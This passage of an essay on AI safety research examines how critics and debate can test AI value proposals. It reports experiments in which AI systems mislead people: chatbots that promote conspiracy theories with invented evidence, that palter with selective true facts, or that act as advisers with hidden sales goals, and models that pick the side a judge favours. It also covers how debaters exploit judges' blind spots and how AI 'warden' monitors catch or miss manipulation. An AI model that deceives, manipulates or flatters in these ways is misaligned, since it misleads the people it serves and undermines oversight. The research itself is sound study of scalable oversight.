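In the Elo rating system, the weaker player's expected score is 24 per cent for a gap of 200 points, 9 per cent for 400 and 3 per cent for 600. Critics of value proposals need not follow the same curve, but it shows how quickly a moderate disadvantage can become a severe one. Adding critics can make up for some of it. If each had an independent 9 per cent chance of exposing a flaw, the chance that at least one of ten would expose it is 61 per cent, though it would be lower if the critics shared blind spots.

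### Flaws that nobody can locate

A capable critic may know that an obfuscated argument has a flaw but be unable to say where it is, unlike in the cases discussed so far. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, after dishonest debaters had used such arguments in experiments with people.

The simplest example is about prime numbers. A quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime without revealing what divides it. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none between X and the number itself. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two reasons is false, but may need centuries of computing to find out which.

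A value proposal could contain the same kind of argument. The drafters might claim that their rules would never force an assistant to deceive a user, and support this with 200 short analyses, one for each kind of conversation. An experienced critic is sure that at least one analysis is wrong, but she has time to check only ten. If there is exactly one mistake, she has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. A ratifier who began by thinking it 50 per cent likely that the analyses contained a mistake should lower that only to 49 per cent after ten clean checks.

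The ratifiers then see 200 specific reasons from the proposer and a vague complaint from the critic. They can't simply side with the critic, because anyone could make the same complaint about a sound argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that the earlier form of debate could not solve this problem. A dishonest debater could break an easy question into hard ones, and the opponent would lose even if it knew that a flaw existed.

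### Letting the critic estimate instead of locate

Prover-estimator debate lets the opponent say how likely each part of an argument is to be true, instead of having to find the false part. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the protocol in four steps:

1. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. Another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true, assuming that the earlier ones are true.
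3. The prover picks one smaller claim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or right.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a human judge to decide.

At each stage, the judge also checks whether the new estimates fit the estimator's previous one. The prover gains points when it correctly predicts the direction of an error and loses points when it doesn't. The estimator's score is the negative of the prover's.

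Suppose a false claim rests on four steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can give the steps probabilities of 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0, each assuming the earlier steps are true. The first is 3/4 because there is a one in four chance that the mistake is there. The last is 0 because if the first three steps are true, the fourth must be wrong. The product is 0, which is the correct probability for the whole claim. The prover can only guess which estimate to challenge, so on average it earns about nothing.

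If all four steps were true and the prover knew it, the prover could win by saying that the estimate of 0 was too low. A prover therefore does better by making claims it knows to be true.

The method assumes that the prover and the estimator are about equally capable. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the proof assumes both can draw on the same knowledge and rules of thumb, as two copies of one model can. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may be able to use arguments that the estimator can't defend against. So the protocol doesn't help when the critic is much weaker than the proposer. Using a copy of the proposer as the critic would make them equally capable, but the copy would share the proposer's blind spots.

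The honest prover also needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds if each estimate is slightly wrong. For example, suppose an argument rests on five independent pieces of evidence, each 90 per cent reliable. If the conclusion follows when most of them hold, it is 99 per cent reliable. If the argument is instead a chain of five independent steps, each 90 per cent reliable, that must all be true, the conclusion is only 59 per cent reliable. Without stability, lying still doesn't benefit a prover, but an honest prover may be unable to win.

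Many important claims in a value proposal are fragile. "These rules never require deception" is false if it has a single exception, and the stability condition excludes arguments in which every step has to be right, as Barnes pointed out in the comments. Independent evidence may also be hard to find. Five surveys that all used the same misleading question are closer to one piece of evidence than five. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate may fail on tasks without clear answers because nobody has a good way to combine evidence of this kind.

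Barnes admired the theory but doubted that it solved the examples she had used to introduce the problem. Irving agreed that the result should not change anyone's mind much about how serious obfuscated arguments are, and said that most later experiments had been too small to detect them.

Another reader asked about human judges who share a bias, such as always finding cheerful claims more probable. The prover could then choose smaller claims that exploit the bias, which Irving called a big issue. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests a partial remedy in which the critic may overrule the human judge on a small fixed share of questions. The prover then wins only if its argument would survive that many human mistakes. But on questions without known answers, it is hard to tell how large the share should be.

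Testers can use part of this idea without running the whole protocol. They can let a critic say, "I think there is a 70 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere in these 200 analyses," and show ratifiers her record on calibration proposals. If about seven in ten of the arguments she gave that figure did contain a mistake, her doubt deserves attention even though she can't locate the error. They can also ask the drafters to replace a sweeping claim with a narrower one that the critics have time to check fully.

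### Flaws that take years to surface

Some flaws in a proposal would escape every critic alive today. The writer Wei Dai has long argued that philosophy makes slow progress. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he writes that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical thinking is and how it can succeed. Judging by fields such as metaethics, he thinks this could take at least several decades.

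Dai made a related objection in an online exchange with Irving about debate. Someone who faces an unfamiliar kind of question may give a confused answer or need a long time to think. There is no quick way to become confident in a philosophical answer. In decision theory, the study of rational choice, closer study revealed flaws in formal proposals that had looked good at first. Dai also worries that people readily accept bad philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them.

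A critique test that lasts a month has little chance of catching such a flaw. If people had a 5 per cent chance of discovering it each year, they would have a 0.4 per cent chance in the first month and a 64 per cent chance over 20 years. AI critics that could do ten years' worth of thinking in a month would raise the one-month chance to 40 per cent. But this assumes that they are good at philosophy as well as fast, and that ratifiers could recognise the objection when they heard it.

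Irving broadly shared the concern but was more optimistic. He compared philosophical theories to Newton's physics, which is wrong but works well within a wide range of speeds and sizes. Dai objected that nobody can formally define the range in which philosophical theories are right. He thought it would be disastrous to build an AI system that answered physics questions with Newton's theory instead of human judgement, especially if it had adversaries.

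Irving answered that people can notice a theory's limits before they can replace it, as physicists did long before they had relativity or quantum theory. People overseeing an AI system might similarly be able to tell that a question lies outside the range where their ideas are reliable, and decline to answer it. He conceded that this means giving up some correct answers the AI system could give, which is acceptable only if people can get by without them. Dai still thought decision theory was far more confusing than Irving's comparison suggested.

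The proposer could describe a strange question as a familiar one, hiding the fact that people's ideas may not cover it. A clause about keeping users' secrets does resemble problems that doctors and priests have faced for centuries. But a clause that gives each copy of an AI system an equal say in a decision may sound like ordinary fairness, even though nobody has experience with voters who can make a million copies of themselves overnight. Testers can ask critics to name the clauses that go beyond human experience, including any they don't object to, and let ratifiers leave those clauses undecided while approving the rest.

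## When the critics mislead

A capable critic can also get a sound proposal rejected by arguing well for a bad objection. Suppose a clause says, "If a user says they are about to kill themselves, the assistant tells them it is calling an ambulance, and then calls one." A critic writes that, during a trial, the assistant sent ambulances to 43 people who were in no danger. One was a teenager who had quoted a song lyric and came downstairs to find paramedics talking to her parents. This is true, but the critic omits that the assistant also sent ambulances to 212 people who were in danger. A ratifier who votes no may be rejecting a clause she would support if she knew both numbers.

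Sound calibration proposals can reveal that critics are doing this kind of damage. They don't show what causes it or how to prevent it.

### Style that sways judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater's style can sway human judges when the evidence stays the same. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. Each gave an opening account, an argument and a rebuttal. The researchers then had an AI model rewrite one debater's argument and rebuttal using one of four techniques:

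- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to the facts it presented first and builds the whole case around them.
- **Fallacies:** the debater relies on a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon:** the debater uses legal or forensic language that adds no information.
- **Length:** the debater uses many more words and details than the argument needs.

Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit. The techniques moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The honest accuser used them as often as the other debater did, so they helped a debater whether right or wrong. A shift of that size would lower a proposal's approval from 55 per cent to 46.

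The estimates for the individual techniques ran from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was significant alone, because only 72 to 76 people saw each one, so we can't tell which ones work. The researchers also chose debates that were likely to produce an effect. They showed each rewritten debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away. The 8.6 points are therefore a better guide to critics who first test their arguments on AI models than to critics who merely write at length or favour technical words.

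Only 30 per cent of judges who read a rewritten debate correctly named the side that had used a technique. Those who did chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. But judges were asked about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased just because they had rejected it. Judges reported noticing bias in 49 per cent of the debates that contained no technique, almost as often as in the others. Knowing about a technique beforehand did not help them resist it.

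Judges who looked for inconsistencies seemed less affected. Two of the eight who gave inconsistencies as their reason chose the side using a technique, compared with 119 of the other 188 who gave reasons. Eight people are too few to support a conclusion, and they had all read the easiest of the four stories. Still, it is easy to ask ratifiers to look for contradictions in both the draft and the critique, and testers can use calibration proposals to find out whether it helps.

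### Chatbots and moral views

A detective story has a right answer, which might limit how far a judge strays, but many clauses in a value proposal have no right answer. Two experiments show that chatbots can move people's moral judgements in either direction.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that argued for leniency if their rating was high and for strictness if it was low. For four other acts, a second chatbot kept the conversation away from morality.

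Forty-seven people returned two weeks later. Their average rating of acts for which the chatbot had urged leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. The chatbot had also urged 26 of them to be stricter about some acts, and their average rating of those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the conversation and was 4.67 at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over time, citing an increase in the standardised effect sizes. But the ratings did not change significantly between the conversation and the follow-up, so it is safer to conclude only that the shift lasted.

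The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings also tend to drift there when people rate the same thing again. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check on this, since ratings of those acts started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation for their results.

An experiment with two opposing chatbots avoids the problem. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave 124 people 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, each participant discussed the same dilemmas with a randomly assigned chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from consequences. The researchers used people's answers to estimate how strongly each person leaned towards each kind of reasoning.

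The chatbots made the two groups' scores diverge. Afterwards, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rules than the other group, and people who had talked to the consequence-based one scored 0.98 higher on consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. Some participants may have remembered their answers, because they saw the same dilemmas each time.

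Neither group made a mistake that anyone could correct, because philosophers still disagree about whether it is better to reason from rules or from consequences. But the results of a critique test could depend on which kind of reasoning its critics use. Critics who reason from rules might object that the ambulance clause overrides the user's consent, while critics who reason from consequences might accept it because it saves lives. Testers can include both kinds of critics and report how approval changes after each. Waiting two weeks before the final vote won't remove the critics' influence, though the effects of AI persuasion on British policy views had mostly faded after five to ten months.

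### How much truth helps

Misleading critics would be less of a worry if people found true arguments more convincing than false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI system then argued for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

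| AI system | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, arguing for the truth had no advantage on average. People even rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them. But arguing for the truth did produce more large changes. With the safeguards removed, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for one.

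The third row is more encouraging. When GPT-4o had to be accurate, its effect fell by almost two-thirds if it was promoting a theory but hardly changed if it was arguing against one. Part of the fall came from the 15 per cent of conversations in which it did not promote the theory at all. In many of these, it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

Other research suggests why accuracy matters. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory, and changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points, but an AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8. Neither warning people that the AI would try to change their minds nor presenting the conversation as a debate made a detectable difference, though the experiment could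 have missed differences smaller than six or seven points. In a second experiment, a single written message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a conversation, so written critiques can also be persuasive.

People respond to facts, but they also respond to false statements that look like facts, and they are bad at telling the two apart. The side arguing for the truth gains an advantage when something stops the other side from inventing evidence. Testers can tell AI critics to use only accurate arguments, and should let a critic report that it found no serious objections.

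How well the instruction works will depend on the model. Costello and colleagues also tested four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 generally complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Between 41 and 89 per cent of the claims they made for the theories were false.

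### Invented and trivial objections

AI critics can also make false objections without being told to mislead. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that longer critiques of computer code were more likely to include imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave AI systems 15 clean papers on astrophysics and 15 on machine learning, and a panel judged which of the reported errors were clearly false. On the machine-learning papers, less than 10 per cent of the reported errors were clearly false for six of the nine systems, and 11.5 to 22.7 per cent were for the other three.

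Even if few objections are false, a critique with more objections is more likely to include a false one. If one objection in ten is false and the errors are independent, a critique with ten objections has a 65 per cent chance of containing at least one false objection. With three objections, the chance is 27 per cent.

Other tasks produce far more invented objections. *PatRe* (2026), which tests AI models as patent examiners, found that the models often rejected applications they should have allowed. On three of the legal grounds for rejection, they invented violations at rates of 48 to 73 per cent. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) describes AI reviewers that confidently criticised figures in scientific papers although they had received only the text.

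Critics may invent fewer objections when they are free to approve. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments had that freedom, and in every pairing of models they wrongly endorsed bad answers more often than they made up objections to good ones. Testers can therefore ask each critic for a private verdict before it argues against the proposal, including a rating of how serious each objection is, and show ratifiers that rating beside the objection. An objection will probably do less harm if ratifiers can see that the critic rated it two out of ten.

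Many weak objections are true but add little. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examined 100 AI criticisms of scientific papers that matched none of the limitations experts had listed. Only 13 per cent were plainly wrong, but 20 per cent repeated something already acknowledged in the paper. Another 40 per cent raised a real limitation in more detail than the experts had. Ratifiers who see a list of 15 weak objections may be swayed by its length. Limiting each critic to its three best objections would reduce this effect.

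Human critics are not necessarily more reliable than AI critics. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of published papers, some written by people and some by AI systems. A reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60 per cent on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, while the best human reviewer of each paper averaged 48 per cent.

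### Checking the critics' claims

Fact-checking works best before ratifiers read the critique. Later corrections can also work, but their results are harder to interpret. When Costello and colleagues told people that the AI had misled them and had it rebut its own false claims, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. A ratifier who learns that a critic deceived her may similarly end up favouring the proposal more than she did before the test, even if other objections to it are good.

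Fact-checks also help people decide how far to trust each critic. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the advice 67 per cent of the time if the adviser was always right and 21 per cent if it was always wrong. Without this feedback, they followed it 38 per cent of the time if the adviser was always right and 48 per cent if it was always wrong. If ratifiers will hear from the same critics several times, testers should publish the fact-checks after each round.

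Checking individual claims doesn't catch a critic who misleads with true ones. Every statement about the 43 mistaken ambulances would pass such a check. Costello and colleagues call this tactic paltering, and it probably explains why GPT-4o still raised belief in false theories when it had to be accurate. Even in the most accurate quarter of its conversations promoting a theory, belief rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

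The checker therefore also has to look for what the critique leaves out. For the ambulance clause, the checker would find out how many people in real danger the assistant helped, and print that number next to the 43. The checker then has to judge which missing facts matter, and a checker who likes the proposal will notice more of the facts that favour it. Two checkers with opposing views could each suggest additions, and the testers could print those that both accept as true and relevant.

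### A right of reply

The proposer's supporters have a good reason to find the missing 212, so they may catch in their reply what a checker overlooks. Hearing a second speaker also seemed to protect correct judgements in experiments on debate. But in Liu and colleagues' detective debates, style still influenced the verdicts even though both sides spoke.

Those debates were a limited test of whether replying helps. The researchers rewrote one side's argument but left the other side's words unchanged, so the opponent had answered the plain version and had no chance to point out a fallacy in the rewrite or explain that a paragraph of forensic language described only a dent in the carpet. The result suggests that a reply written in advance isn't enough. It doesn't show what would happen if the opponent could answer the critique that ratifiers read.

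Testers should therefore give the final critique to the proposer's side before it writes its reply. They should also apply the same checks and length limit to the reply, because the proposer can use the same techniques. A reply that mentions that the assistant saved 212 people but omits the 43 misleads as much as the critique did.

### A third system that flags manipulation

A separate AI system can read a conversation and warn people of possible manipulation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people who made decisions with an AI adviser, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in. Some advisers had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. Half of the experimental conditions included a "warden", a second AI system that read the conversation and could send the person private warnings but could not block anything.

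Advisers with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4 per cent of the time without the warden and 30.4 per cent with it. The warden was a weaker model than the adviser it watched, and weaker wardens also helped in simulations where AI models stood in for the people. Testers may therefore be able to monitor the critics with a less capable system.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the adviser was honest, people made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often if they had a warden. This cost matters more if most critics are honest. Let m be the share of critics who mislead. If people respond to critiques as they did to these advisers, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm when

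35.0 × m > 8.6 × (1 − m)

This requires m to be above about 0.20. If only one critic in ten misleads, the warden would talk more people out of good objections than it would save from bad ones.

In the hiring task, the warden's false alarms often came from mistaking an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the person. This should worry testers, because a critic of a value proposal spends most of her time discussing such trade-offs. If a warden told ratifiers that the critic was using an emotional story to manipulate them, some might ignore a true account of a child whom a clause would harm.

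Testers can reduce this risk by letting the warden flag only specific faults, such as a misquoted clause or a missing number, and requiring it to show the evidence. The warden should also check the draft and the proposer's reply, because if it checked only the critique, all its false alarms would favour the proposal.

### Juries and shared mistakes

Even with these precautions, some misleading objections will reach the ratifiers. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI systems. The danger for debate is systematic error, where judges err in the same direction. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. He proposes replacing the single judge with a jury, but warns that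 this helps only when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. If they share a bias, combining their votes can make the error worse.

Suppose that five ratifiers decide by majority vote, and a misleading objection has a probability q of persuading each of them. If their errors are independent, it persuades a majority with probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

The table gives the result for four invented cases.

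| Chance of misleading each juror | One juror misled | Majority of five misled |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for every objection, independently | 30% | 16% |
| 30%, but all five always react alike | 30% | 30% |
| 90% for a quarter of objections, 10% for the rest | 30% | 25% |
| 90%, because the critic always chooses the objections that work best | 90% | 99% |

If the jurors' errors are independent, a jury of five nearly halves the risk. If the jurors all react alike, the jury is no better than a single juror. In the third row, the jury is almost never wrong about most objections but nearly always wrong about the quarter that exploit a shared blind spot. A critic who knows which objections those are can raise only those, and the jury then does worse than a single juror. Voting raised accuracy when groups judged debates on science and technology, but nobody in those experiments was looking for the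 group's weakest point.

Testers can make some shared errors cancel out by varying the order in which judges hear the two sides. Liu and colleagues found that judges named the real culprit 63 per cent of the time when his accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when his accuser spoke second. If everyone heard the true case second, the majority of a large group would almost certainly be wrong. If half heard it first, about 52 per cent would be right, a narrow majority. But changing the order won't help if nearly everyone finds the frightened teenager more moving than a figure of 212.

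Another approach is the modified debate in which the critic may overrule the human judge on a small share of questions, so that only an argument that survives that many mistakes can win. Suppose that Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Beforehand, Bob writes a rule that picks out the questions on which he may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If R(x) = 1 means that the rule picks out question x, then it has to satisfy

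P(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest share of questions on which people are likely to be wrong. If ε is 0.02, Bob can overrule the judge on up to 2 per cent of questions.

If Alice defends a value proposal, Bob's extra power makes it harder for both bad and sound proposals to pass. To protect sound proposals from misleading critics, the critic has to play Alice's role and argue that the clause has a serious flaw. Her objection to the ambulance clause might then fail, because it depends on a single human judgement, that 43 false alarms are too many, and Bob could overrule it. An objection that two clauses conflict in a dozen separate cases would survive even if Bob overruled the human on one or two of them.

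This works only if ε is right, and its value depends on which questions it covers. People might be wrong about 1 per cent of everyday questions, while a skilled debater asks only questions from that 1 per cent. If ε is a share of all everyday questions, Bob may also be able to overrule every answer about one narrow clause, since those answers are such a small part of the total. Counting only the questions that debaters ask avoids both problems, but gives less reason to expect the share of errors to be small.

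Testers can estimate ε for questions of value by comparing ratifiers' quick answers with those of people who have had more time and help. A panel might spend a week with ambulance crews, people who have survived a suicide attempt and people who received an ambulance they didn't need. If the panel's answers differ from the ratifiers' on 10 per cent of questions, an ε of 0.02 is probably too low. If the two groups agree on everything, both may be right, or they may share a bias that a week wasn't enough to remove.

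## Choosing critics who are independent

Critics can share a bias with the proposer, as ratifiers can with each other. Such a critic may argue honestly and well but never mention the draft's worst flaw. Independence, which should prevent this, has three parts. A critic has separate interests if she gains nothing when people approve the proposal. She has separate errors if she doesn't miss what the proposer misses. She has a free choice of objections if nobody else decides what she may criticise.

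Suppose a company's AI system drafts the clause "If a user seems lonely, the assistant encourages them to keep talking to it." The company earns more the longer people talk. The clause also rests on the assumption that lonely people have nobody else to talk to, but a lonely widower might skip his weekly card game to stay home and talk to the assistant.

If the critic is a copy of the proposer, the testers can give it a different incentive by rewarding it for exposing flaws, much as debate rewards two copies of one model for defeating each other. It is harder to keep the critic from repeating the proposer's mistakes, because a system that overlooked the card game when it wrote the clause will probably overlook it again when it attacks the clause.

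A different model from the same developer may mention the card game. But the company still profits from the clause, and it decides how to train the model and which version the testers receive. If it has trained all its models to describe AI companionship warmly, the critic may rarely mention the widower, even if the company hasn't forbidden any objection.

A critic can't freely choose her objections if the proposer instructs her. A lecturer with no stake in the company might think of the widower at once. But if the proposer asks her only to look for contradictions between clauses, she will truthfully report that she found none. Ratifiers may then conclude that the clause has no serious flaw.

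### Assigned and sincere opposition

A critic can be independent in all three ways and still oppose the proposal only because that is her job. Psychologists have tested whether this matters by comparing devil's advocates with dissenters who seem sincere. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), a first-person account by the experimenter, describes two of these experiments.

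In the first experiment, each participant discussed a personal injury case by computer with three other people, whose messages the researchers had written in advance. Participants all favoured low compensation. In some groups, one of the others argued for a high award, either as his apparent opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. He made the same arguments in both cases. Participants who faced apparently sincere dissent then listed thoughts on both sides of the question. Those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in defence of their own position, so the challenge may have made them more resistant to opposing arguments.

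*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes the second experiment, which tested ways to improve the devil's advocate. Some participants knew that the advocate believed what she was arguing, some knew that she believed the opposite, and some did not know her view. None of these versions worked as well as a dissenter who had not been assigned the role and appeared sincere. Only that dissenter led participants to think of more solutions to a management problem, and more creative ones.

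The dissenters followed a script, so the experiments show the effect of appearing sincere, not that sincere critics find better objections. The researchers also measured thoughts and solutions rather than votes. Still, a ratifier who knows that a critic is playing a role may spend her time defending the proposal instead of reconsidering it. Testers can recruit some critics who already oppose the proposal and tell ratifiers which critics those are. Pretending that an assigned critic is sincere isn't a solution, because that would deceive the people whose approval the testers want to understand.

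Assigned opposition may still be useful where people already disagree. In Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey's *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, groups of three decided how to divide money between two options. Escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a losing choice, fell in groups that had a devil's advocate and whose members had initially preferred different options.

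The Catholic Church, whose devil's advocate Mill had cited, used assigned opposition for almost four centuries. According to Spirituality & Health, it introduced the office in 1587. The advocate, whose official title was promoter of the faith, might argue, for example, that all the miracles of a candidate for sainthood were fraudulent. *Divinus Perfectionis Magister* (John Paul II, 1983) reformed the procedure and cut back the role. The Vatican still has a promoter of the faith, but he is no longer assigned to oppose every candidate.

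When the Church later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. He was clearly sincere. One of his objections was that she wanted to convert people to Catholicism. The Church does not consider that a fault, and it decided that his argument was irrelevant. Testers also need critics who understand what the ratifiers value, because a sincere opponent who rejects the ratifiers' basic aims may never raise the objection that would change their minds.

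### AI critics and their own opinions

Whether an AI critic can be sincere is a harder question. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used consistency as a practical substitute in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, which preceded the study with human judges. They asked four models 300 moral and other subjective questions several times, then asked reworded versions. If a model kept giving the same answer, the researchers treated it as the model's prior belief. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models were consistent.

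The models then debated these questions in front of a weaker AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they defended their prior beliefs. But when another AI judge compared individual arguments by the same model, it preferred those against the model's beliefs. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and found that they tended to offer more evidence.

The first result may partly reflect the judge's own opinions. About 85 per cent of the time, the judge picked the same side of a question whoever was arguing. If the judge shared many of the debaters' beliefs, the debaters would win more often when defending those beliefs, even if they argued no better. Human judges with different opinions might respond differently, so the study is weak evidence that testers should use only AI critics who "believe" their objections.

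Testers can include both critics that reject a clause and critics assigned to argue against it. To find the first kind, they can ask each AI system privately what it thinks of the clause, repeat the question in different words, and choose systems that consistently reject it. An assigned critic may still write a clear, well-supported objection that these critics don't raise.

The researchers also told each model about a judge whose opinions conflicted with the model's prior belief, then let the model choose a side. The models often chose the side they expected the judge to favour. An AI critic that knows the ratifiers' opinions might similarly leave out an unwelcome objection, so it should list its objections before it learns anything about the ratifiers.

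In some of the debates, the second speaker in each round could read the first speaker's argument before replying. The second speaker won significantly more than half of these debates in all but one pairing of models. A reply to the critique may therefore have an advantage just because it comes last, which is another reason to vary the order of the two sides.

### Why ten critics may count as few

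Testers might hope that the AI critics in a large group will make different mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured this for critics of value proposals, but several researchers have measured how often AI systems make the same mistakes on questions with known answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two answers. They calculated the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same questions. The number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence as n real ones is

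n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, a hundred judges would count as fewer than 1.8.

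Suppose that each of ten critics misses 30 per cent of serious flaws. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss the same flaw about six times in a million. But suppose instead that a fifth of flaws lie in a blind spot they all share, and that each critic misses an eighth of the rest. Each still misses 30 per cent overall, but all ten now miss the same flaw 20 per cent of the time. The correlation between any two critics' misses is 0.58, so the ten count as only 1.6 independent critics. If all ten report finding nothing, the ratifiers learn little more than they would from one critic.

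Choosing critics from different companies may not make them much more independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a test of nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors were so similar that the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. The three pairs with the most similar errors were each made up of models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

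Kohli estimates that panels of people were about twice as independent. This may overstate people's independence, because the correct answer to each question was whatever most of the 100 human participants had said. If most of them made the same mistake, it counted as the right answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models from the same developer share more errors. In one dataset of 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed. Having the same developer added about 2 percentage points in that dataset and 7 in a larger one. More accurate models also shared more errors. When one model marked another's answers, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because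 it accepted mistakes it would have made too. A proposer's developer should therefore not supply all the critics, but choosing critics from its competitors does more to reduce shared interests than shared errors.

Mixing models of different ability looks more promising. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading and small models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 judges to 3.8. But the small models were less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right slightly less often than a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok. Weak critics can also fail to help ratifiers for reasons unrelated to shared errors.

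However, critics don't have to vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. Their majority vote was right only 84.3 per cent of the time, worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, because the models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer. A vote can't identify a correct answer that only one model gives. But if one critic in fifteen quotes two conflicting clauses, ratifiers can check the clauses even though the other fourteen noticed nothing.

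Testers should therefore choose each new critic for the flaws it finds that the others miss, measured on calibration proposals with planted flaws. Suppose critic A finds 14 of 20 planted flaws. Critic B finds 13, but A also found 12 of them. Critic C finds only 8, including 4 that A missed. A and B together find 15, while A and C find 18, so C is the better second critic despite finding fewer alone. With only 20 flaws, the difference could be luck. Kohli's estimates of independence became stable after about 200 questions, so testers may need to plant several flaws in each proposal to have enough.

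### Finding the missing arguments

Critics with different blind spots can still miss an argument that matters to some ratifiers. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a bot that looks for such gaps. They first asked 66 experts in politics, universities and civil society about using AI in healthcare, and listed the arguments in their answers. Groups of four or five people then discussed the subject online for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with the list and added an argument that nobody had mentioned.

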